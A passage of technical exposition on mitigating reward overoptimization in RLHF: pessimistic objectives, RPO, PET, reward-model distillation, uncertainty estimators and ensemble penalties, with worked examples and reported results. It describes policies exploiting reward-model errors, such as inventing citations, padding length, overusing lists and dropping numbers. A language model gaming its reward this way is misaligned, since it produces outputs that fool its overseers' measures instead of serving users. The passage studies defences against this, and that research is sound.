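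With n comparisons, the learned policy's shortfall in true reward against any comparison policy π′ is at most on the order of

(1/γ) · √(d/n) · ‖φ_π′ − v‖,

where γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest possible reward gap. The last factor measures how well the data cover π′, and no other policy's coverage appears in the bound.

Let J(π) be a policy's true lead over the baseline and Ĵ(π) its lower limit over the set of plausible reward functions. If the true reward is in the set, the learned policy π̂ satisfies J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂). Because π̂ has the highest lower limit, Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π′) for any other policy π′. The shortfall J(π′) − J(π̂) is therefore at most J(π′) − Ĵ(π′), which depends only on how much the lower limit underestimates π′. Maximizing the best estimate of the reward gives no such guarantee, because it can select any policy whose reward is overestimated.

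Zhu and colleagues prove the difference with a four-action problem. The policy that maximizes the best estimate falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average, regardless of the number of comparisons n, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n. They also simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The error in the estimated weights, measured along the directions covered by the data, kept shrinking, but the policy that relied on those weights remained poor.

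### What the assumptions mean for a neural reward model

Reward-model training normally changes the whole network, including the features, so there is no fixed Σ and the set of plausible reward functions has no simple shape. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks, and they leave open how to build valid confidence sets when the features change slowly. They regard the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a rough substitute.

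Even with frozen features, the bound is far too loose to use. The final layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 features. With 60,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.26, and if rewards can differ by up to four points, 1/γ is about 57. Their product is about 15 points before multiplying by the coverage factor, while the largest possible shortfall is four points.

The guarantee also requires that the model can represent the true reward function. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to responses of 50 to 150 words, every plausible line slopes upward once there are enough comparisons. Even the worst line then gives a 400-word response a higher score than a 150-word one, although the true reward decreases beyond 200 words. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a partial remedy called DRPO, whose estimates remain consistent if either the preference model or the model of the reference policy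 is correct.

### Deriving Regularized Preference Optimization

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a version of pessimism that needs neither a confidence set nor a separate reward model. It starts from this problem:

maximize over π the minimum over r of η · {E[r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)} + L(r),

where y comes from the policy, y₀ comes from a baseline policy, and L is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The minimization looks for a reward function that gives the policy little or no lead over the baseline, but a function that contradicts the comparisons pays for it through L. A larger η makes the objective more pessimistic. Three steps turn it into a loss for the policy.

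1. Exchange the order, so that the minimization over r is on the outside and the maximization over π on the inside.
2. Solve the inside. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the familiar π_r, proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), and the part in braces becomes E[β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀)].
3. Write the reward in terms of its optimal policy, as DPO does. Then β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀) = −β log[π_r(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)], and L(r) becomes the DPO loss.

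Since π_ref is fixed, its part is a constant, and what remains is

L_RPO = L_DPO + ηβ · E[−log π(y₀|x)].

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

One of their examples, with three responses a, b and c, shows what the term does. The reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data contain a single comparison, in which a beat b. As in the earlier three-response example, the DPO loss lets probability move to the response outside the data, here c. Suppose the reference policy is also the baseline, and η and β are both 1. The RPO optimum then assigns 69% to a, 21% to b and 10% to c. When the policy has a separate parameter for each response, a response that appears in no comparison keeps exactly its reference probability, whatever η and β are.

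In their experiments, however, Liu and colleagues used the chosen responses as the baseline. The extra term in the example is then −log π(a), and the optimal policy always produces a, based on a single label. This baseline keeps probability from shifting to c and is consistent with the theory because the data cover the chosen responses well, but it offers little protection against a mistaken label.

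### When the exchange fails

Exchanging the minimum and the maximum can change the answer. Suppose only two reward functions fit the data, both equally well. One gives response A a point and B nothing, and the other does the reverse. The reference policy, which is also the baseline, gives each response half the time. In the original order, the policy has to do well under both functions, so it also gives each response half the time, and its worst-case lead over the baseline is zero. In the exchanged order, the reward function is chosen first. If it is the one that favours A and β is 0.5, the policy then gives A 88% of the time. If the other function is the true one, this policy scores 0.38 points below the baseline.

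The argument works if the average of the two functions is also allowed, because A and B tie under the average and shifting the policy between them does not increase its reward. Liu and colleagues' theorem therefore requires a condition close to convexity, which holds if averages of plausible reward functions also belong to the family. Linear reward models satisfy this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because averaging two networks' scores usually gives scores that no single network of that size can produce.

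Under this condition, RPO's shortfall against a comparison policy shrinks as 1/√n. The bound on this shortfall grows with the square of a coverage coefficient, which measures a reward function's error in estimating the comparison policy's lead relative to its typical error on the dataset's pairs. The result is not limited to linear rewards, but it assumes that the family contains the true reward. Like χPO's bound, this bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

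### RPO on language models

Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral with UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 prompts and one based on Gemma with a smaller mixture of preference data. They used the same settings for DPO and RPO, apart from RPO's added term. In the table, MT-Bench scores are GPT-4's grades out of ten for two-turn conversations, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for length.

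| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the other method, held-out prompts | 44% | 56% | 46% | 54% |
| MT-Bench | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

RPO did better every time, but by small margins. Each direct comparison used 150 prompts, so the standard error is about four points and neither result is clearly different from an even split. The researchers report that the chosen responses stayed more probable under RPO than under DPO, and treat this as a sign of less overoptimization. But RPO's extra term directly raises the probability of the chosen responses, so this would happen whether or not overoptimization had fallen.

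The researchers also used little pessimism, setting η to 0.005. According to the formula, the supervised term raises a chosen response's log-probability only a hundredth as strongly as the preference term does at the start of training. The two effects become equal when the implicit reward gap reaches 5.3.

Xu and colleagues later compared RPO and DPO on Pythia-1B, using the RPO researchers' code. Over two runs, RPO's summaries beat human-written ones 33.6% of the time, compared with 37.5% for DPO. On a second task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, RPO scored 93.1 and DPO 95.0. RPO's advantage over DPO did not carry over to these tasks, though its settings may suit larger chat models better.

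### PET: making the reward model pessimistic

RPO has to keep the KL penalty, because the substitution of π_r depends on it. Xu and colleagues argue that a penalty on top of pessimism is one precaution too many. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), lowers the reward model's doubtful scores before policy training begins:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on the comparisons.
2. For each prompt in a batch, sample 64 responses from the supervised model and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Sample one more response, at a lower temperature, as the reference.
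3. Update the reward model to reduce r(x, best of 64) − r(x, reference) + w · L, where L is the Bradley-Terry loss and w is 10. Repeat the last two steps for one pass through the data.
4. Train the policy on the finished reward model with PPO and no KL penalty.

The update lowers the score of whichever response currently scores highest, unless the comparisons support that score. In the invented-citation example, about 6% of the batches of 64 contain a response with an invented citation. That response is likely to score highest in its batch, and the update then lowers its score. This barely raises the preference loss, because the data include almost no such responses. Lowering the score of a kind of response that raters have often preferred would raise the loss much more.

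PET does not need the second derivatives that make PARL and foresighted policy optimization so computationally demanding. Best-of-64 selection maximizes the same quantity that the reward model is trained to minimize, so a small change in the selection has no effect on that quantity at the optimum, and the ordinary gradient is enough.

Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling with the pessimistic reward model does nearly as well as best-of-N sampling with any other reward function, provided the data cover the policy that the other function produces. Their bound is Liu and colleagues' bound without the KL term. But their proof assumes that the learned reward function is the worst case for the learned policy, which was false in the example with two reward functions. Liu and colleagues justify this step with the convexity-like condition and the KL penalty, which makes the best policy unique.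 Xu and colleagues drop the penalty and state no such condition.

The theorem also does not cover the policy that PPO produces. Best-of-64 sampling can move at most about 3.2 nats from the model that generates the samples, whereas the PPO policy ended 114 nats from the reference policy. PET lowers scores only for the kinds of responses that appear among 64 samples. PPO can reach other kinds, and experiments must test whether the scores remain safe for those.

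### Testing PET without a KL penalty

The main experiments used Pythia-1B as both policy and reward model to summarize Reddit posts. Qwen2.5-32B judged the summaries against human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

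The best evidence for PET is that, without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, while training on the pessimistic one did not. Adding the penalty to PET lowered its result from 40.8% to 36.0%, which fits the researchers' argument that two forms of caution together can restrict the policy too much. But the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty reached 40.2%, so by this measure PET replaced the penalty without improving much on it. In direct comparisons over two runs, PET's summaries beat those of PPO with a penalty 57% of the time and those of DPO 51% of the time.

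PET also improved best-of-N sampling, but reduced overoptimization does not easily explain the gains. The win rate rose from 28.4% to 38.2% with 16 samples, but only from 34.2% to 36.8% with 128. Protection against overoptimization should matter more as the number of samples grows, and the ordinary reward model showed no decline over this range. The extra round of training may have improved the reward model in other ways. The experiment did not include a reward model given the same extra training on the preference loss alone, which would have tested this.

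On film reviews, a classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final score, so the true reward was known. PET scored 98.3 in the first run, above DPO's 95.0. PET's average over two runs was 96.1, which implies a score of about 93.9 in the second, below DPO.

The claim that a pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary has therefore been tested on only one small model and two narrow tasks, in two runs. Policy training lasted a single epoch, and the paper lists the range of tasks and the model size as limitations. Larger policies trained for longer would search much further beyond the responses that PET has corrected.

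### Distilling a family of reward models

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, keep DPO's implicit rewards from growing without limit by training an ordinary reward model first and then fitting the policy to its scores. The loss for a pair of responses is

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − u)²,

where u is the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, as in DPO. Unlike IPO's fixed target, the target here depends on the reward model, so training pushes a clear preference further than a narrow one and stops in both cases. Developers can compute the scores once, in advance, and the policy never has to generate text during training. If the pairs cover every possible response, the policy with the lowest loss is the optimal one for that reward model.

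To allow for errors in the reward model, Fisch and colleagues extend the method to a family of reward models and maximize the policy's lead over the reference policy under the worst member. They point out that a small family may contain nothing close to the true reward, while in a very rich one, some member penalizes every departure from the reference policy, so the policy hardly moves. This already happens in the two-function example.

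Under their theorem, the solution is whichever of the family members' optimal policies has the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π). This again depends on exchanging the minimum and the maximum. In the two-function example, the theorem's solution gives one response 88% of the time, although staying at an even split has a better worst case. The result requires a family that includes averages of its reward functions, which a handful of separate reward models does not.

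In practice, they minimize

min over i of (distillation loss for reward model i) + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The second term differs only by a constant from RPO's supervised term with the reference policy as the baseline. In each batch, the first term selects the reward model that the policy already matches best, which is quite far from searching for the worst case.

The experiments tested what happens when summary length misleads the reward model. The researchers trained an "oracle" reward model on a large summarization preference dataset, then used it to relabel the pairs and later to score the policies. They drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time. To build the family, they trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases.

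When longer summaries won half the time or less, every method that used distillation beat DPO and IPO, and the family of five reward models generally did best. Distilling a single reward model did best when longer summaries won more than 60% of the time. DPO with the KL term but without distillation did no better than the distillation methods, so fitting the policy to explicit scores seems to matter more than the added pessimism.

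The family of reward models probably helped because the researchers who built it knew which misleading feature to vary, in this case summary length. When the training set favoured short summaries, the policy often matched reward models with the opposite bias, and the oracle itself leaned toward longer summaries. A family made of checkpoints from one reward model's training, which requires no such knowledge, gave no gain.

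On Anthropic's helpfulness data, to which the researchers added no bias, the differences nearly disappeared. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the policy trained on a family of reward models won 49.7% of comparisons against DPO and lost 46.9%, and the rest were ties. When the policy was distilled from a single reward model instead, it and DPO each won 48.2%.

### Pessimism and exploration

All of these methods assume a fixed dataset. If developers can collect more comparisons, pessimism is a poor way to choose them. In the opening example, the pessimistic policy always gives the detailed answer. If raters see only that policy's responses, they never compare the rare answer again, and the estimate of its lead stays between −0.8 and 3.6 points. Even if the rare answer is the best response by a wide margin, further rounds of training would not reveal that.

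Exploration uses the same confidence set in the opposite way. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking raters to compare the pair of answers whose difference in features the data cover worst. In the example, one more comparison of the rare answer with the plain one cuts the standard error of the rare answer's lead from about 1.12 to 1.02. One more comparison of the detailed answer cuts the standard error of that answer's lead only from 0.225 to 0.224. Liu, Shi and Sun add that a comparison provides little information if its outcome is nearly certain, so the most useful comparisons are both poorly covered by the data and hard to predict.

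RPO's derivation changes little if the policy is judged by the most favourable plausible reward function instead of the worst. The optimizations over policies and reward functions are then both maximizations, so their order doesn't matter. The supervised term keeps its form but changes sign, so training pushes the policy away from the baseline's responses. The weight on this term has to stay small because the loss can decrease without bound as those responses become less likely.

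Developers can use both principles if they gather data with one policy and release another. Raters then see the risky responses before users do, and a pessimistic policy can adopt the ones they rate highly. *RLHF Workflow* similarly divides the work between two policies in each round.

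## Estimating a reward model's uncertainty

Pessimistic methods depend on identifying which reward functions are consistent with the preference data. There is a formula for doing this with a linear model with fixed features, but not with a neural reward model, so researchers estimate how far each score could be from the true value. An ordinary reward model doesn't provide this estimate, although the probability it assigns to a preference can be mistaken for one.

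### What a preference probability measures

A reward model's preference probability estimates how often raters would choose a response, but it doesn't show how much evidence supports that estimate. In the example with plain, detailed and rare answers, a fitted reward model gives the detailed answer a 0.73 probability of beating the plain one, based on 100 comparisons, and the rare answer 0.80, based on five. The estimate for the rare answer is much less certain, although its higher probability makes the model look more certain about it. Its 95% range is 0.31 to 0.97, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for the detailed answer.

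A probability near 0.5 can mean that people disagree. Suppose 1,000 people compare a brief summary with a thorough one and half choose each. The correct probability is 0.5, and asking another thousand people would not change it. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as more data is collected. For example, the reward model gives the invented citations a 98% chance of being preferred to ordinary responses, and a few hundred comparisons would correct the error.

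Training several models on the same task makes it possible to separate the two. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimators, sets out the standard decomposition. If p is a model's predicted probability and the rater's choice is coded as 1 or 0, then

total variance = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p).

The first term is epistemic uncertainty and the second is rater disagreement. If five models all predict 0.5, the total is 0.25 and all of it is rater disagreement. If they predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average and the total stay the same, but 0.08 of the total is now epistemic.

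The distinction matters when developers choose which comparisons to label. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that labeling the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5 worked no better than labeling random pairs. They suspect that this rule mostly picks pairs on which people disagree, where one more label teaches the model little.

### Ensembles and their costs

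The table lists the main estimators. The backbone is the large network that turns a response into an embedding (a list of numbers), and a head is the small final part that turns the embedding into a score. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a network's weights and trains a small set of changes to them, called an adapter.

| Estimator | What developers train | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
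| Full ensemble | Several complete reward models | Mean score and spread | Training, memory and scoring all multiply |
| Several heads | One backbone with several heads | Mean score and spread | Little more than one reward model |
| LoRA ensemble | Several adapters for one frozen backbone | Mean score and spread | Little memory, but one pass through the network per adapter |
| Dropout | One network, with some units randomly switched off | Mean score and spread over repeated tries | Repeated computation after the dropout layer |
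| Bayesian final layer | One linear head | Score and standard deviation | One matrix calculation per response |
| Quantile model with conformal calibration | One network with several outputs | Median score and interval | Numerical ratings, some of them held back |

Memory is the main obstacle to full ensembles. Every member has to stay loaded while the policy trains, and the same memory could hold one larger and more accurate reward model (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*).

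*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three complete reward models of 1.3 billion parameters with a single model with three linear heads. Policies trained on either reached similar gold scores. The single model needed only one pass through the preference data, while each member of the full ensemble was trained for three.

Heads that share a backbone can easily become copies of one another. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads and adds a penalty that keeps each one close to its own random starting weights, which preserves some variety.

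An ensemble's spread can also be large for reasons unrelated to uncertainty, because the Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the gaps between scores. Two reward models can produce the same gaps and still differ by three points on every response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty on (r_chosen + r_rejected)² during training, which centres each pair's scores near zero.

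### Variance from a response's embedding

A Bayesian final layer needs only one reward model. The score is θ · z, where z is the response's embedding and θ the head's weights. Before training, the method assumes that the weights follow a normal distribution around zero. After training, it approximates the remaining uncertainty by a normal distribution around the fitted weights, with covariance H⁻¹, where

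H = Σ w · (z_chosen − z_rejected)(z_chosen − z_rejected)ᵀ + λI.

This is the matrix Σ from pessimistic maximum likelihood, summed instead of averaged, with each comparison weighted by w = p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability. The constant λ sets how strongly the initial assumption holds the head's weights near zero. The standard deviation of a response's score is then

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

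Suppose the plain answer has the embedding (0, 0), the detailed answer (1, 0) and the rare answer (0, 1). The 100 comparisons with the detailed answer contribute 100 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 19.7 to H, and the five with the rare answer contribute 5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.8. With λ close to zero, u is 0.225 for the detailed answer and 1.12 for the rare one. These are the standard errors used to calculate the ranges given earlier. *RewardUQ* leaves out w so that H can be updated with little computation as new comparisons arrive. The values of u then become 0.10 and 0.45. The rare answer still has the higher uncertainty, but the scale has to be corrected afterwards.

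Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula, but their matrix adds up the embeddings of individual responses instead of the differences within pairs. It measures whether a response resembles the training data, not whether the comparisons tested the features that distinguish it from other responses. If every training pair matched two long answers or two short ones, their matrix would show good coverage of length, although no rater had ever chosen between a long answer and a short one. H would show that the data contain no information about whether raters prefer long or short answers.

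Either calculation takes on the order of d² multiplications for an embedding of d numbers. With 4,096 numbers, that is about 17 million per response, while a 7-billion-parameter backbone performs roughly 7 billion per token. Developers can also add the estimate to a reward model they have already trained.

The weakness is that both formulas treat the embedding as given. Zhang and colleagues derive theirs for an infinitely wide network, and their error bound includes a constant that they drop because it is the same for every response. If the backbone gives a real citation and an invented one nearly the same embedding, the two responses get nearly the same uncertainty, even if raters rarely saw invented ones.

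### Quantiles and conformal prediction

Some reward models output a distribution of rewards for each response. The simplest predict a mean and a variance. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts quantiles, the values below which given shares of the ratings should fall. For the 90% quantile, the training loss is 0.9 for each point the prediction is too low and 0.1 for each point it is too high, so the loss is lowest when 90% of ratings lie below the prediction. Training this way requires numerical ratings, such as helpfulness scores, rather than comparisons. The predicted median serves as the reward.

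The quantiles may be wrong, so the method corrects them with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to calculate how wide the intervals must be. Suppose a model outputs 11 quantiles, which mark off ten intervals.

1. For each held-out response, start with the narrowest interval and count how many adjacent intervals the narrowest block must contain before it includes the actual rating.
2. Sort these counts. For 90% coverage with 999 held-out responses, take the 900th smallest.
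3. For any new response, output the narrowest block with that many intervals.

If the new response comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its count is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 1,000, so the interval includes the true rating at least 90% of the time. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the network, but it is an average over responses. If one response in 1,000 contains an invented citation, the intervals could miss the true rating of every such response without noticeably lowering the average. The guarantee also stops holding once the policy starts writing different responses, and Pan and colleagues warn that a severe shift during policy training may make the intervals unreliable. They prove a stronger guarantee for individual responses, but it holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity and if the estimated quantiles converge to the right values.

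Interval width also doesn't reliably measure epistemic uncertainty. If people rate a provocative joke anywhere from 1 to 5, the model should predict a wide interval however much data it has. But for an unfamiliar response, the training loss doesn't stop the network from predicting quantiles that are close together and wrong.

This method had a mean squared error of 0.383 on the half of the UltraFeedback test responses it was most certain about, compared with 0.473 for a full ensemble on its own most certain half. Each method makes its own predictions and picks its own half, so the lower error reflects both better scoring and better estimates of uncertainty. The experiments used fixed datasets, and Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to later work, although they say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking.

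### How informative the estimates are

*RewardUQ* compared four of these estimators under the same conditions: 20 heads, eight LoRA adapters, a Bayesian final layer, and 20 random dropout patterns applied to the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO. It left out full ensembles. The researchers trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested on RewardBench. They started from general Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or from Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

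Each estimator gives every response an interval around its score. The paper counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Its ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

confident correct / (correct + 0.2 · wrong) − confident wrong / (wrong + 0.2 · correct).

A model that ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and is confident about 60 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20, scores 0.71 − 0.14 = 0.58. If it were confident about all 100 pairs, it would score 0.40.

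The Bayesian final layer performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of estimator. Methods that freeze the backbone did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. They fell behind LoRA and dropout, which also adjust the backbone, when they started from a general model, as most earlier work had done.

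Larger models scored higher, with diminishing returns. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing returns to overconfidence in larger models, but its calibration plots for two Qwen3 sizes show slight overconfidence in the smaller model, so the explanation is uncertain.

Calibration was similar across methods. Predicted probabilities usually differed from actual preference rates by less than 0.10 on average, and the error of the interval bounds was mostly below 0.04. The bound error counts only cases where the true rate falls outside the bounds, so a model could get zero error by always predicting an interval from 0 to 1.

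Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble is more uncertain where it is more wrong. They fine-tuned each member from the same pretrained language model, with a new random final layer and a different sample of the data. They replaced the human raters with a reward model trained on the full dataset so that they would know the correct probabilities exactly. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but the rank correlation between its members' disagreement and its error was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Labeling the pairs with the most disagreement was no better than labeling pairs chosen at random.

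Ahmed and colleagues suggest that Gleave and Irving's ensemble may have had low diversity because it was tested only on summarization, and report that their own heads captured uncertainty better on varied instructions. Gleave and Irving trained every layer of every member, not just heads on a shared backbone as Ahmed and colleagues describe, so the low diversity persisted even with full fine-tuning.

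The two studies measured different things, which is why their advice seems to conflict. *RewardUQ* recommends building on one strong reward model, while Gleave and Irving recommend training several different language models. A better backbone raises the ranking score directly by making more predictions correct, but it does not necessarily make the remaining errors easier to detect.

### Why the members of an ensemble can be wrong together

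Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can reveal only the errors they do not share. Suppose each of K reward models has an error with standard deviation s, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The expected variance among the members is (1 − ρ)s², while the variance of the average score's error is s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

With five models, s = 1 and independent errors, the models' predictions spread by about 1.0 and their average is off by about 0.45, so the spread overestimates the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the spread falls to 0.45 and the average's error rises to 0.92. Using 100 models instead of five would leave the spread unchanged and reduce the error only to 0.90.

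Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much of this correlation comes from pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models at each size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. The researchers then used one reward model to select the best of several responses and scored that response with the others. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as the selecting one gave the response much higher scores than those fine-tuned from a different one, and the gap persisted at the largest size. When selecting the best of 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time.

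Separate pretraining therefore makes an ensemble more informative, but few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times. It also doesn't remove other causes of shared errors. All 25 reward models learned from the same human comparisons, so a preference for length in those labels would affect them all.

### Training models to find disagreement

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, tested whether disagreement among preference models can help find their errors. They trained five preference models from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on different prompts, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in place of human raters. On held-out pairs, the ensemble agreed with DeepSeek 92.0% of the time in the tenth where the five models disagreed least and 59.4% of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most.

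Disagreement still predicted errors moderately well. A randomly chosen error had more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. Checking how close the average probability was to 0.5 did better, at 71%. One reason is that a prediction can count as an error when the two responses are nearly tied, and a probability near 0.5 identifies those pairs. However, closeness to 0.5 would be a poor target for a search, because a policy could reach 0.5 every time by copying the other response.

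The researchers then trained two policies against each other. One wrote a response meant to cause little disagreement, and the other saw it and wrote an alternative meant to cause as much as possible. The share of their pairs that exceeded a fixed disagreement threshold rose from 10% before training to 33.7% afterwards. The share of all pairs that both exceeded the threshold and reversed DeepSeek's preference rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

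But the flagged pairs became less likely to be errors. The share that were reversals fell from about 44% before training (4.4% out of 10%) to 29.7% after. Reversals among all pairs also fell, from 34.3% to 19.4%, so a rater who labeled random pairs from the untrained policies would have found reversals slightly more often than one who labeled the trained policies' flagged pairs. Many of the untrained policies' reversals may have been near-ties, which matter less. When only clear preferences are counted, flagged reversals still rose from 2.6% to 7.0% of all pairs. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models on what the search found, so it remains unknown whether these pairs are good training data.

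### Uncertainty on an optimized policy's responses

Uncertainty estimates that work on a fixed benchmark can fail in RLHF, where training pushes the policy toward high scores. To test an estimator under these conditions, researchers can save the policy at several points in training, sample responses from each version, and compare the estimated uncertainty with the actual error, as measured by a gold reward model or new human ratings. Average uncertainty can rise because of good new responses as well as bad ones, so researchers need to check that the estimate is high where the score is inflated, and high enough to reflect the size of the error. For example, if an ensemble's members all score an invented citation between 3.5 and 4.5 when the score should be five points lower, their spread of at most one point greatly understates the error.

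Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their embedding-based estimate, using known true rewards. They report that the estimate tracked the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward as overoptimization set in. *RewardUQ* deliberately left policy training out of its comparison, so its rankings may not hold when a policy is trained.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that as they trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, their reward models' rankings of the policies' summaries agreed less on average. Agreement fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining.

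The ensemble's estimate of uncertainty did not rise for some of the worst exploits. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the helpfulness data, but they grew to roughly half of the output whether a policy was trained on the ensemble's average score or on any of three individual members. Summaries doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers, whichever member supplied the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls near the training data but underestimate it far from that data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

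## Using reward uncertainty in policy training

An uncertainty estimate affects the policy only if it is part of the training objective. The usual method lowers a response's score when the reward models in an ensemble disagree about that score. Other methods apply the penalty to a whole batch, make smaller updates when scores are uncertain, or use the estimate only to choose among responses already generated.

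### Three ways to combine an ensemble's scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several scores into one reward:

- the mean of the scores;
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization.

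Suppose five reward models score a response 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1. The mean is 2.2, the minimum is −1 and the sample variance is 3.2. All five models give a rival response a score of 2. The mean rule prefers the disputed response by 0.2 points, while the minimum rule prefers the rival by 3. With λ at 0.1, the variance rule gives the disputed response 2.2 − 0.32 = 1.88, so the rival wins narrowly. (Coste and colleagues divide by the number of models instead of one less, which gives a variance of 2.56 and a score of 1.94. The ranking is the same.)

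The best choice depends on which models are wrong. If four of them overrate a confident tone and the fifth does not, the minimum rule keeps the policy from exploiting that error. But if only the fifth is wrong and it underrates a good response, the minimum rule underrates that response too. This risk grows with the size of the ensemble. When the models have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 points below the true reward, and the lowest of 20 is 1.87 points below it.

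Only differences in reward affect what the policy learns, so deducting the same amount from every response has no effect. The minimum and variance rules therefore change training only when the models disagree more about some responses than others. They give little protection against errors that the models share. If all five models score an invented citation between 3.5 and 4.5 when its true reward is −1, the minimum is still at least 3.5, and the variance rule with λ = 0.1 deducts at most 0.03 points.

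### A formula that covers all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the rules from a single problem. They treat a response's reward as a random variable with distribution p. For an ensemble, p makes each model's score equally likely. The problem is to find the distribution Q that gives the lowest expected reward, with a charge for moving away from p:

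minimize E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) over Q.

The solution uses the same algebra as the formula for π*. Combining the two terms gives β · E_Q[log(Q / (p · e^(−r/β)))]. Let Z be the average of e^(−r/β) under p. Dividing p · e^(−r/β) by Z produces a proper distribution, Q*, and the objective becomes β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z. The divergence is zero when Q equals Q*, which leaves the pessimistic reward

r̃ = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

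When β is very large, moving away from p costs too much and r̃ equals the mean. As β approaches zero, Q* puts all its weight on the lowest score and r̃ approaches the minimum. Between these limits, r̃ can be expanded as

r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where κ₃ is the average cubed distance from the mean. If p is a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero. The result is then exactly the variance rule, with λ = 1/(2β).

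The table applies both versions to the disputed response. The rival scores 2 at every β, because all the models agree on it.

| β | Weight of the dissenting model in Q* | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −0.60 | −4.20 |

At β = 0.25, the normal approximation falls far below every score in the ensemble, although no weighted average of the five scores can be less than −1. The exact formula always gives a value between the lowest score and β log K above it, where K is the number of models. With five models and β = 0.25, that range is only 0.40 points wide, so the exact formula is close to the minimum rule.

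Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal approximation for small ensembles, because a few scores give poor estimates of the later terms. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71%. They also suggest using the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty as β, so that developers don't have to tune λ, although they acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes.

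This default looks far too severe for weak KL penalties. Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and used a λ of 0.1 in some runs. For that KL coefficient, the default would set λ to 50 and deduct 160 points from the disputed response. Hahami and colleagues derived their default rather than arriving at it by training policies with it. They suggest that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for variances that do not match the reward models' real errors.

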